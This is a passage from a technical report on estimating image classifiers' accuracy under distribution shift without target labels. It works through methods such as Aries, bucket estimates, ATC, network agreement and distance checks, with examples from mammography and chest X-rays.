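Other entries in the table are wrong or doubtful. For DenseNet121, the bucket estimate and the 0.7 cut-off have identical errors for all 13 corruptions. The cut-off's figures are probably a copying error, because the bucket figures fit the rest of the table. For example, where the bucket estimate is 5.67 points too high and the confident-share estimate is 5.80 too low, their average is about 0.07 too low, which matches the printed error for Aries. The cut-off's true results are unknown. For ResNet101, the 0.8 cut-off has a printed error of 51.87 points on images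 with altered contrast. This is impossible because the true accuracy was 50.18%, so an estimate between 0% and 100% could be off by at most 50.18 points. Hu reprinted the table in the dissertation without correcting the duplicate figures.

### Comparison with labelling a few images

Hu and colleagues also compared Aries with three methods that select 50 to 180 target images to label and estimate accuracy from them. The first selects images at random. The second, cross entropy-based sampling, builds a sample whose internal features resemble those of the whole set. The third, PACE, groups the images into clusters and picks typical examples from each. Aries gave the best estimate in 96 of 128 comparisons.

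Sampling error helps explain this result. With 100 random labels and an accuracy of 57.5%, the standard error is 4.9 points, so a method that is usually within one point of the truth should beat random selection most of the time. The two more elaborate methods did not consistently beat random selection, and their errors fluctuated as the number of labels changed. For ResNet20 on brightened images, the error of cross entropy-based sampling ranged from 0.01 to 2.44 points.

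There may also be better ways to choose the images. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps. Methods that favour diverse inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it, which include both of the more elaborate alternatives to Aries.

### Natural shifts and replication

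As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of Aries on natural shifts or an independent replication. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that data collected in real use would be a good further test, but say it is hard to collect and label enough. They argue that their 13 corruptions are diverse enough, and cite an earlier study in which corrupted images differed from the original test data more than naturally shifted data did. But the size of a shift doesn't determine whether accuracy within each bucket stays the same, and a small change in the mix of patients could alter it more than heavy fog does.

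The chapter on Aries uses only corrupted images, although suitable data with natural shifts already existed. Hu used such data, including photographs from wildlife cameras, to test a method for choosing retraining data in another chapter of the same dissertation. Leaving out natural shifts is common in the field. Of 26 papers on choosing test inputs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues surveyed, eight used corrupted data, only two used natural shifts and none changed the frequencies of the classes.

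A later comparison, *ODP Bench* (Yu, 2025), reports results separately for synthetic and natural shifts, for methods including MaNo and the nuclear norm. A replication study, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), tested three other tools for judging whether a network's predictions are reliable.

Anyone could rerun the original experiment, because the repository that the paper links to, wellido's *Source Code of Aries*, contains code for both Aries and the competing methods. A rerun could correct the doubtful table entries and report the accuracy of every bucket on every corruption. To test Aries on natural shifts, researchers would also need labelled target data and would have to set the dropout rate and the number of buckets before looking at the labels.

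## Why the relation breaks under distribution shift

When a classifier's accuracy differs between source and target data, the change has two parts:

change in accuracy = sum over buckets of (target share − source share) × (source accuracy)
+ sum over buckets of (target share) × (target accuracy − source accuracy).

The first sum comes from a change in the mix of easy and hard images, and the bucket estimate includes all of it. The second comes from changes in accuracy within the buckets, which the estimate leaves out. So, apart from sampling error, the estimate's error is the second sum with its sign reversed. The terms of this sum can cancel, as they may have for VGG16 on brightened images. But several common shifts lower accuracy in nearly every bucket, so the terms don't cancel and the estimate is too high, as it was in most of Hu and colleagues' tests.

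### Noise

In the earlier two-Gaussian example, the class centres lie at distance 1 on either side of the boundary, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a worn detector adds random noise to every measurement, which raises the standard deviation to 1.5. The old boundary is still the best one, but accuracy falls from 84.1% to 74.8%.

The noise also moves inputs away from the boundary, because an input close to it usually ends up further away whichever way the noise pushes it. The average distance rises from 1.17 to 1.45, and the share of inputs more than 2 away rises from 16% to 28%. Many of these inputs have crossed the boundary and are now far from it on the wrong side, so accuracy falls at every distance.

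| Distance from the boundary | Source accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 60.9% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 70.9% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 85.5% |

With very fine buckets, the bucket estimate for the noisy data is about 86.3%. The new mix of distances adds 2.2 points to the source accuracy, but the change within the buckets, which the estimate misses, subtracts 11.5. The hospital would be closer if it assumed that accuracy hadn't changed, which would be off by only 9.3 points.

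Noise makes real networks overconfident too. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10-C and found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on the four kinds of noise, more than on any other family of corruptions. On six other corruptions that they made themselves, average confidence differed from accuracy by 9.1 points on average.

Noise also made the logit margin worse at ranking predictions. Its AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions fell from 0.921 on unaltered images to 0.753 on noisy ones, where a score measuring how much a slight blur changed the prediction reached 0.878. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if it changes a prediction, the noise had probably caused that prediction. The hospital could therefore trust some predictions more than others with similar margins.

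The hospital would find this hard to exploit. Combining the stability measures with confidence raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh had labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.009 when all their labelled images were clean.

### Groups hidden within a bucket

A bucket can also lose accuracy because the mix of images in it changes, as in the earlier example of two scanners. Breast density could have the same effect, since dense tissue makes mammograms harder to read. Suppose that, at some distance from the boundary, the system is right on 95% of images with little dense tissue and 65% of images with a lot of it. If the hospital starts inviting younger women, whose tissue is usually denser, and the mix at this distance changes from 80/20 to 30/70, the bucket's accuracy falls from 89% to 74%, but the bucket estimate still uses 89%.

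If dense images tend to lie closer to the boundary, more images will move into the lower buckets and the estimate will reflect part of the fall in accuracy, but it will miss the 15 points lost within this bucket. Reweighting could correct this only if the hospital recorded tissue density and its source data included dense images. Without such images, the 65% could not be measured from the labelled data.

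### New kinds of image in a familiar class

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied this last case. They trained networks to recognise broad categories using only some subtypes of each, then tested the networks on the rest. In one experiment, they sorted ImageNet photographs into 25 categories such as dogs and big cats, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 for testing. They ran similar experiments on CIFAR-100, on two sets of ImageNet classes from the BREEDS benchmark, and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-50.

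| Data set | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

Across all networks, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and BREEDS, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across the four datasets.

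Su and colleagues also come close to testing the invariance condition, with top softmax probability in place of distance. They calibrated the ImageNet network on labelled images of the seen subtypes, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on those subtypes to 1.4 points. On unseen subtypes, accuracy was below the calibrated confidence in every confidence group, and the average gap was 17.8 points. A bucket estimate based on top softmax probability would therefore have been about 78%, while the true accuracy was 61%.

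Confidence reflects lost accuracy better on corrupted images than on unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to images of the seen subtypes and compared them with the unseen subtypes at the same loss of accuracy. Corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. A blurred photograph registers as unusual to the network, but a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal doesn't. Hu and colleagues tested Aries only on corrupted images, so the errors they report may poorly predict its errors on new subtypes.

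The damage varied greatly between categories. Accuracy on big cats, which had only three subtypes in the training data, fell from 96.0% to 5.3%. Overconfidence on new subtypes was generally lower for categories with more training subtypes, with a rank correlation of −0.82 across the 25 categories. A further experiment supports a causal link. When Su and colleagues raised the number of training subtypes per category from one to four without adding images, calibration error on unseen subtypes rose by 23 points instead of 31.

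Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet also helped, but calibration error still rose by 12.8 points on the unseen subtypes, compared with 19.2 points without pretraining.

The hospital couldn't count on noticing new subtypes either. Top softmax probability separated unseen from seen subtypes with an AUROC of 0.72 on ImageNet. A measure of how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre did slightly worse than chance, at 0.45. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only on broad categories learns similar features for all the subtypes in a category, so a new subtype's features resemble those of the old ones. If the source data lacked a rare kind of tumour, images of it could land far from the boundary, on the "normal" side.

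### Changed class frequencies

Whether label shift breaks the relation depends on how accurate the classifier is on each class at a given distance.

In the two-Gaussian example, an input at distance 1 has an 88.1% chance of being on the correct side, whichever class it comes from. Any change in the hospital's class frequencies would therefore leave accuracy at each distance the same.

This symmetry disappears if the classes were unequal in the training data. Suppose 27% of the training inputs come from the class centred at 1 and the rest from the class centred at −1. The best boundary then moves from 0 to 0.5, because predicting the rarer class requires stronger evidence. At distance 1 from this boundary, the classifier is right on 73.1% of inputs from the rarer class and 95.3% of inputs from the more common class. The table shows how accuracy at this distance depends on the class frequencies.

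| Share of the class that was rare in training | Accuracy at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| 27%, as in the source data | 88.1% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 73% | 78.0% |

Nearly all screening examinations are normal. If a clinic used a screening system on women who already had symptoms, a much larger share would have tumours, and the accuracy measured in screening at each distance from the decision boundary might no longer hold.

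Kalita and Singh found a similar pattern in retinal scans. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. The test data contained all four classes equally often. Networks with frozen ImageNet features classified 57% to 66% of the test scans correctly, but kept the same prediction under 91% to 94% of the mild image changes. One of these networks recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. One of the six changes, a rotation of 2 degrees, left these small images unchanged, so the stability figures are somewhat too high.

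To test whether the class frequencies were responsible, Kalita and Singh added log(test frequency / training frequency) to each class's logit. Across 33 training runs, this raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% and narrowed the gap between the average consistency score and accuracy from 26.4 to 16.2 points. When they estimated the test frequencies from unlabelled scans instead of using the true ones, the gap narrowed only to 22.4 points.

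The other 60% has no clear explanation. Features learned from everyday photographs don't fully account for it, because a network trained only on retinal scans also had a large gap.

Kalita and Singh then created the same problem on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. Accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The network classified only 9% of the bird and cat images correctly, but its predicted labels for these images stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes. Label stability is only a rough proxy for distance, but these results suggest that many errors on rare classes don't lie close to the boundary, where a bucket estimate would predict them.

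### Inputs far from the training data

Images can also differ so much from the training data that the network has no good basis for its prediction. Ideally, these images would fall near the boundary, where the bucket estimate of accuracy would be low.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. The network has a finite number of linear regions, so an input that is scaled up far enough enters a region it never leaves. In that region the logits change at constant rates, so unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit and the top softmax probability approaches 1. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that nothing beyond the training data causes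 the network to form new bends, so the outermost linear pieces extend indefinitely.

The first classifier in this report, with logit difference 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 10, has only one such region. At (20, 15), its logit margin is 110 and the distance to the boundary is 22, compared with 2 and 0.4 at (2, 1.5). If all the training data had measurements below 5, the data would not justify the extra confidence at (20, 15), but the point would still fall in the top bucket.

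Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. They therefore also ran experiments. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on images of random noise. The house numbers and noise images belonged to none of its ten classes, so all those predictions were wrong.

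They also multiplied the pixel values of noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then moved the values back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

Later work found that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly different from their training data, using eight data sets that included corrupted photographs, sketches and product reviews. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved towards a constant prediction. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training data.

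Their explanation is that the later layers respond strongly only to a few combinations of features that matter for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these combinations less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which are the same for every input.

These findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues made inputs larger and larger in a fixed direction, whereas Kang and colleagues used changes such as rotation, noise and a different drawing style. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, confidence also fell on the unrelated images, though it stayed high for predictions that were always wrong.

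The constant prediction may also be confident if the classes are imbalanced. With ten equally common classes, it gives each a probability of 0.1. But if 97% of a mammogram classifier's training images were normal, its constant prediction would be "normal" with 97% confidence. As images became less familiar, the network's predictions could move towards that confident "normal".

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes some of the overconfidence to relying on a single set of weights. Averaging over many plausible sets, as dropout does approximately, can reduce this overconfidence. But *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) shows that, with a simple average of this kind, confidence far from the data levels off below 1 but not necessarily at 50%, which would express complete uncertainty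 between two classes.

### Changed labels and misleading features

A new labelling rule leaves the bucket estimate unchanged, as in the earlier example of the lowered speed limit, so the estimate can miss a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the camera system classified every car correctly when the limit was 50, and three quarters of the cars within 20 of that boundary travel at between 30 and 50. When the limit drops to 30, accuracy among all the cars within that distance falls from 100% to 25%, but the estimate remains 100%.

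A network can also rely on a feature that predicts the label only in the source data. Suppose each image has two measurements, one that reflects the disease and one that reflects the clinic where the image was taken. In the source data, sick patients mostly attend one clinic and healthy patients the other, so the class centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), again with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary weights both measurements equally and has an accuracy of 92.1%.

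If the clinics then swap patients, the centres become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two measurements now cancel on average, and accuracy falls to 50% at every distance. The inputs move closer to the boundary, but the bucket estimate falls only to 82.8%. The estimate changes as if a larger share of the images were difficult, even though the network can no longer tell the classes apart at all.

Deliberately altered images are a further case in which confidence becomes misleading, as Kalita and Singh also found.

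### The size of a shift does not determine the loss

The hospital can't reliably avoid these problems by measuring how different the new images are and trusting the bucket estimate only when the difference is small, because a small shift can do harm where a larger one does none.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained models to tell code with a security flaw from its repaired version. Half of the examples were flawed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For each piece of code, they measured the distance from its features to those of the most similar training example, which is different from its distance to the decision boundary.

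| Test data | Average distance from training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code from software projects absent from training | about 0.65 | 51.7% |
| Code with flaws disclosed later than those in training | 0.705 | 57.4% |

The later code was further from the training data, but the model classified it more accurately. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar projects caused more errors because their coding conventions made repaired code resemble flawed code from the training set. But the test groups contained only about 300 and 240 pieces of code, so the difference in accuracy is about 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance.

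Distance from the training data did predict accuracy to some extent across the whole test set. One model's accuracy was 83.4% on the closest tenth of the code and 47.9% on the furthest tenth. A larger language model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9% between the closest and furthest tenths, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, covering 14 shifts and two models that classify rows of a table. Accuracy changes ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. One detector, based on distance to the nearest training examples, raised a false alarm every time on the shift with the 9.4-point gain, but raised an alarm only 10% of the time on a new collection of CIFAR-10 photographs, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points.

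Nguyen and colleagues prove that detectors that respond to any change in the inputs can't be fully reliable. If the labelling rule stays the same, accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model is wrong. These detectors also respond when inputs move within the region where the model is right.

In a simulation with two measurements and shifts of matched size, moving the inputs parallel to the class boundary did no harm, but rotating the boundary did.

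The same comparison in the two-Gaussian example shows what happens to the bucket estimate. The class centres are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the boundary is the vertical axis.

| Shift | Movement of each centre | True accuracy | Bucket estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both centres move up | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both centres rotate by 60 degrees around (0, 0) | 1 | 69.1% | 79.6% |

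Both shifts move each centre by the same amount. The estimate would still be exact if the upward shift were a hundred times larger, because the inputs move along the boundary and accuracy depends only on their distance from it. The rotation changes which class is likely at a given point, so accuracy within the buckets falls, and the estimate reflects only about 30% of the total drop in accuracy.

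### Shifts that the relation should survive

The simplest case is a change that depends only on the score used to form the buckets. Suppose the hospital starts sending every image with a large logit margin to a different system, leaving the original system only images with small margins. Average accuracy on the remaining images may be much lower, but because the hospital selected them by margin alone, accuracy within each remaining bucket stays the same. The bucket estimate is therefore correct apart from sampling error.

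The relation also holds for a new mix of patients or classes, as long as, at any given distance, the system is equally accurate on every kind of image. For example, if dense tissue made images harder to classify only by moving them closer to the boundary, the bucket estimate would account for all the accuracy lost when the share of such images grew.

New subtypes can be fairly harmless if the training data already cover a wide range of similar ones. Su and colleagues' ImageNet network was trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on kinds it hadn't seen. Its calibration error rose from 1.4 to 2.2 points for dogs, but from 2.1 to 80.6 for big cats.

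Whether the relation holds can depend on small changes in how images are removed. If the hospital removes images with large margins, the accuracy within each margin bucket stays the same. If radiographers instead remove images in which they can see a lump, they use information that the margin may not contain. The remaining images at a given distance from the boundary could then include a larger share of subtle tumours that the system misses.

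## Which assumptions or labels make an estimate reliable

No method that uses only unlabelled target images can estimate accuracy correctly for every shift. Two target data sets can contain the same images but have different correct labels, as the following steps show for a two-class network.

1. The hospital collects 1,000 new images, and the network makes a prediction for each.
2. In one case, 950 of the predictions are correct.
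3. In another case, the images are identical, but 200 of those 950 have the opposite label, for instance because doctors have revised the diagnostic criteria. Only 750 predictions are correct.
4. A method without target labels receives the same network, source data and images in both cases, so it returns the same estimate.
5. The true accuracies are 95% and 75%, so the estimate is off by at least 10 points in one of the cases.

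Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help, because the two cases can agree on those images too.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that the hospital knows the full distribution of source inputs and labels and the full distribution of target inputs, so there is no sampling error. They also allow the classifier to be any function of the input. Under these assumptions, the available information determines the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if it determines p(y | x) on the target data.

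If the hospital knows p(y | x) and the distribution of inputs, it can compute any classifier's accuracy. Without knowing p(y | x) on the target inputs, it can't do this for every classifier. Suppose two versions of p(y | x), A and B, fit everything the hospital knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the target data. We can build a two-class classifier that, on each of those inputs, predicts the class that is less likely under A than under B. Its accuracy is lower under A, but the hospital can't tell which version is true, so it can't determine the classifier's accuracy.

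The theorem is about all classifiers at once, but the accuracy of one particular network can be determined even when p(y | x) is not. For example, the invariance condition determines only the average accuracy in each bucket, which is enough for the bucket estimate. But the condition is an assumption that unlabelled images can't confirm.

### The same inputs under two kinds of shift

Even a hospital that can rule out most kinds of shift may not know enough to estimate accuracy reliably. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the target data could result from either covariate shift or label shift, and the inputs look the same under both.

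In the earlier one-dimensional Gaussian example, the two source classes are equally common and centred at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A network with its boundary at 0.5 has a source accuracy of 81.2%. If 80% of the target inputs come from the bell curve around 1, its accuracy is 74.0% under label shift, where the class centred at 1 has become more common, and 80.7% under covariate shift, where each input keeps its old class probabilities.

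A hospital that knew the type of shift could get the right answer by reweighting its labelled source data. Under label shift, it would weight examples of the class centred at 1 by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others by 0.4. Under covariate shift, it would weight each example by how common such inputs are in the target data relative to the source data. This works if the source data contain every kind of target input. Each set of weights gives the wrong answer under the other type of shift.

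If the boundary is at 0 in this example, accuracy is 84.1% under both types of shift. Garg and colleagues' claim that the two answers differ for every classifier is therefore too strong, and it comes from a sign error in their derivation. The general theorem does not depend on this step.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for classifiers that return a list of plausible classes instead of a single one. The list must contain the correct class for a set share of the images of each class, for example 90%. A method can always meet this requirement without target labels by listing every class, but such a list is useless. Han and colleagues construct two target data sets with the same inputs. In the first, one class occurs only among images that are easy to recognise, while in the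 second it also occurs among harder ones. A label-free method that meets the requirement on both must often list that class for the harder images, so its lists are needlessly long on the first data set. Han and colleagues stress that this does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that connects the source and target data.

Label-free methods therefore differ mainly in what they assume.

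| How the method estimates accuracy | What must hold on the target data |
|---|---|
| Source accuracy of each bucket, reweighted | Accuracy within each bucket is unchanged |
| Average confidence | Confidence is still calibrated |
| Share of images above a confidence cut-off | Wrong predictions above the cut-off are as numerous as correct ones below it |
| Agreement between two networks | The networks disagree as often as one of them is wrong |
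| A line fitted to the agreement of many networks | Accuracy follows the same line |
| Confidence cut-off plus a distance check | Images far from the training data are misclassified |

### A cut-off on confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, is the simple method that beat ALSA on corrupted images. It estimates target accuracy as the share of target images with confidence above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off so that the share of source images above it equals the source accuracy.

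Suppose ten source images have top softmax probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.55, and the network classifies eight of them correctly. With a cut-off of 0.65, eight images score above it, which matches the number classified correctly. If six of ten target images score above 0.65, the estimated target accuracy is 60%.

The cut-off doesn't have to separate correct from wrong predictions. If the two wrong source predictions have scores of 0.92 and 0.55, ATC counts the one at 0.92 as correct and a correct prediction at 0.61 as wrong. These mistakes cancel on the source data, and the estimate for the target data is exact if such mistakes cancel there too.

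We can also treat the images above and below the cut-off as two buckets. Source accuracy is 87.5% in the upper bucket and 50% in the lower one, so the bucket estimate for the target data is 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%. ATC's 60% can be right only if accuracy within these buckets has changed. In general, ATC predicts a larger change in accuracy than this two-bucket estimate does, unless the cut-off perfectly separates correct from wrong predictions.

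This seems to help in practice. Garg and colleagues compared ATC with a version of the bucket estimate that uses confidence instead of distance. It sorts images into ten groups by top softmax probability and reweights the source accuracy of each group. The table shows average errors in percentage points, after the researchers calibrated each network on source data.

| Target data | Bucket estimate | Average confidence | ATC |
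|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 10.20 | 11.91 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.12 | 8.51 | 2.53 |
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 6.50 | 6.02 | 2.17 |
| Satellite images from later years | 4.31 | 12.84 | 2.70 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.62 |
| BREEDS animals, familiar subtypes | 11.05 | 10.46 | 3.95 |
| BREEDS animals, new subtypes | 26.96 | 26.11 | 14.49 |

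ATC had a smaller error than the bucket estimate in all 20 groups of test sets, including the seven shown here. A likely reason is that accuracy fell within the buckets, which the bucket estimate can't account for. ATC was still off by 14 points on new subtypes of animals and 20 on new subtypes of objects.

Kalita and Singh also found ATC more accurate than average confidence on their own corruptions of CIFAR-10. Its mean error was 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.091 for average confidence. When they replaced the top softmax probability in ATC with their consistency score, the error rose to 0.124.

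Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works for one simple kind of shift. Suppose a mark on the image matches the diagnosis in 90% of source images, and the network partly relies on it. The network is right on every image where the mark matches and on 60% of the others, so its source accuracy is 96%. In their model, the 4% of images below the cut-off all come from the group where the mark doesn't match, and make up 40% of that group. If the mark matches in only half of the target images, accuracy falls to 80%. The share of images below the cut-off rises to 20%, so ATC's estimate is also 80%.

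The proof requires the images within each group to stay the same. When Garg and colleagues removed the target inputs with the clearest signs of their class, ATC overestimated accuracy.

Noise can make ATC as inaccurate as the bucket estimate. In the earlier two-Gaussian example, the worn detector lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 74.8% but moved inputs away from the boundary. When distance is the score, this puts more inputs above the cut-off, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 86.1%, close to the bucket estimate of 86.3%.

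### Agreement between networks

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data from different random starting points and estimate accuracy as the share of target images on which they agree.

Estimating accuracy from how often two networks agree depends on the networks' votes being calibrated. Suppose that, for certain images, 80% of networks trained this way predict "normal" and 20% predict "abnormal", and that 80% of these images are normal. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and two randomly chosen networks agree with the same probability. But if both networks call every image of a new kind of tumour "normal", they always agree and are always wrong. In Garg and colleagues' tests on the product reviews, estimates based on agreement were off by 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC.

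In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that the source and target accuracies of many networks often lie close to a straight line, once each percentage p is converted to Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. When accuracy followed a line, the agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. Their method uses this line and doesn't require agreement to equal accuracy. Agreement can be measured without labels, so the hospital could proceed as follows.

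1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the source images and on the target images.
2. Convert these percentages with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
3. If the points lie far from the line, don't use the estimate.
4. Otherwise, apply the line to the source accuracy of the network in use.

On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to match the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 90% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 81.4%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

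A refined version also uses the network's own agreement with the others on the target data. Its average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on satellite images. Agreement did not follow a line on tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) or photographs from wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam), where R² was 0.23 and 0.42. The refined version's errors on these two datasets were 5.5 and 5.0 points, compared with 11.9 and 12.1 for ATC.

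Baek and colleagues point out that step 3 gives a warning that other methods lack. But the step tests only whether agreement follows a line, not whether accuracy follows the same one. On CIFAR-10.2, another set of new photographs, agreement fitted a line with an R² of 0.996, but the accuracy line had a noticeably lower slope, and the average error was 3.9 points. Agreement doesn't depend on the labels, so no check based on it can detect a change in the labels alone.

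The two lines also matched only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests. The hospital would need several networks, which a vendor might not supply. Someone training the network could instead save copies of it during training, an approach that gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on new ImageNet photographs.

### Distance from the training data

A model's confidence is least trustworthy on images unlike any in its training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) therefore adds a check on an image's distance from the training images, which is different from its distance to the decision boundary.

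For each image, the method computes the average distance from the image's features to those of the 25 most similar training images. The limit is the 99th percentile of this average distance across a set of held-out source images. A target image counts as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's cut-off and its distance is below the limit. For example, if 850 of 1,000 target images pass the confidence test but 150 of those are too far from the training data, the estimate falls from 85% to 70%. A refined version sets a separate limit for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

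The table shows average errors in percentage points for ATC alone and with this refined check.

| Source and target data | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, new staining | 6.86 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS animals, new subtypes | 17.98 | 14.45 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 45.98 | 26.21 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.52 | 15.96 |
| Wildlife cameras, new places | 7.15 | 9.13 |

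Across all the tasks, the check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30%. It also reduced the error of two-network agreement by a median of 13%, so the benefit is not specific to ATC.

The check can only lower an estimate, so it helps when confidence overstates accuracy, the usual problem, but makes an estimate worse if it was already too low. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that it can reject too many images under an extreme shift, such as from photographs to sketches. They attribute the poor result on wildlife camera images to source data that lacked some species, which led to a poor choice of limits.

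The gain on new subtypes of animals was modest, perhaps because, as Su and colleagues found, new subtypes often had features close to those of familiar ones. An image of an unfamiliar tumour would pass both tests if the network computed features for it close to those of normal tissue.

Another method in the comparison assumes that each class is as common in the target data as in the source data, and measures how far the network's outputs depart from those frequencies. It was off by only 12.6 points on the paintings, cartoons and sketches. On a set of tissue images, it was off by 9.9 points, while ATC with the distance check was off by 1.1.

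### Borrowing a second model

FRAP, the method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, blends the network's predictions with CLIP's. CLIP's raw outputs give nearly equal probability to every class, so FRAP first rescales them to match the network's outputs as closely as possible. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.

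Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rescaled CLIP gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The network's weight is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56, so the blended probabilities are about 0.64 and 0.36. FRAP scores the prediction by multiplying the network's probability for each class by the blended probability for that class and adding the products, which gives 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.61. If CLIP had given 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the score would be 0.75. A cut-off chosen on source data then turns the scores into an accuracy estimate, much as in ATC.

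FRAP relies on CLIP being right often enough where the network is wrong. FRAP had the lowest error on 6 of the 18 data sets. These contain mostly everyday photographs, digits and satellite images, so the results are weak evidence of how well FRAP works on mammograms, which may differ as much from CLIP's training data as from the network's. The rescaling also relies on the network's confidence, which is often too high under distribution shift.

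### Tests on chest X-rays

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested confidence-based methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. They trained networks on each collection to detect three conditions, then estimated performance on the other two collections. Across all methods, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from the same collection and about 5 points on the other two.

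Accuracy alone can be misleading in medicine. If 97% of mammograms are normal, a system that always predicts "normal" is 97% accurate but finds no tumours. Flühmann and colleagues therefore apply ATC separately to images with positive and negative predictions. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 images, and the method estimates that 60% of the flagged images and 98% of the others are classified correctly. That implies 60 detected cases and 18 missed ones, so the system finds an estimated 77% of all cases (60/78).

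They then created two shifts of known size. In one, they added white bars to the sides of some X-rays, so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images, and varied that share in the test data. As misleading bars became more common, the networks' accuracy fell, and the estimates fell too, but not far enough. When misleading bars were rarer than in training, the estimates were too low. ATC and its extension did best but did not match the exact result that Garg and colleagues proved for their simpler model.

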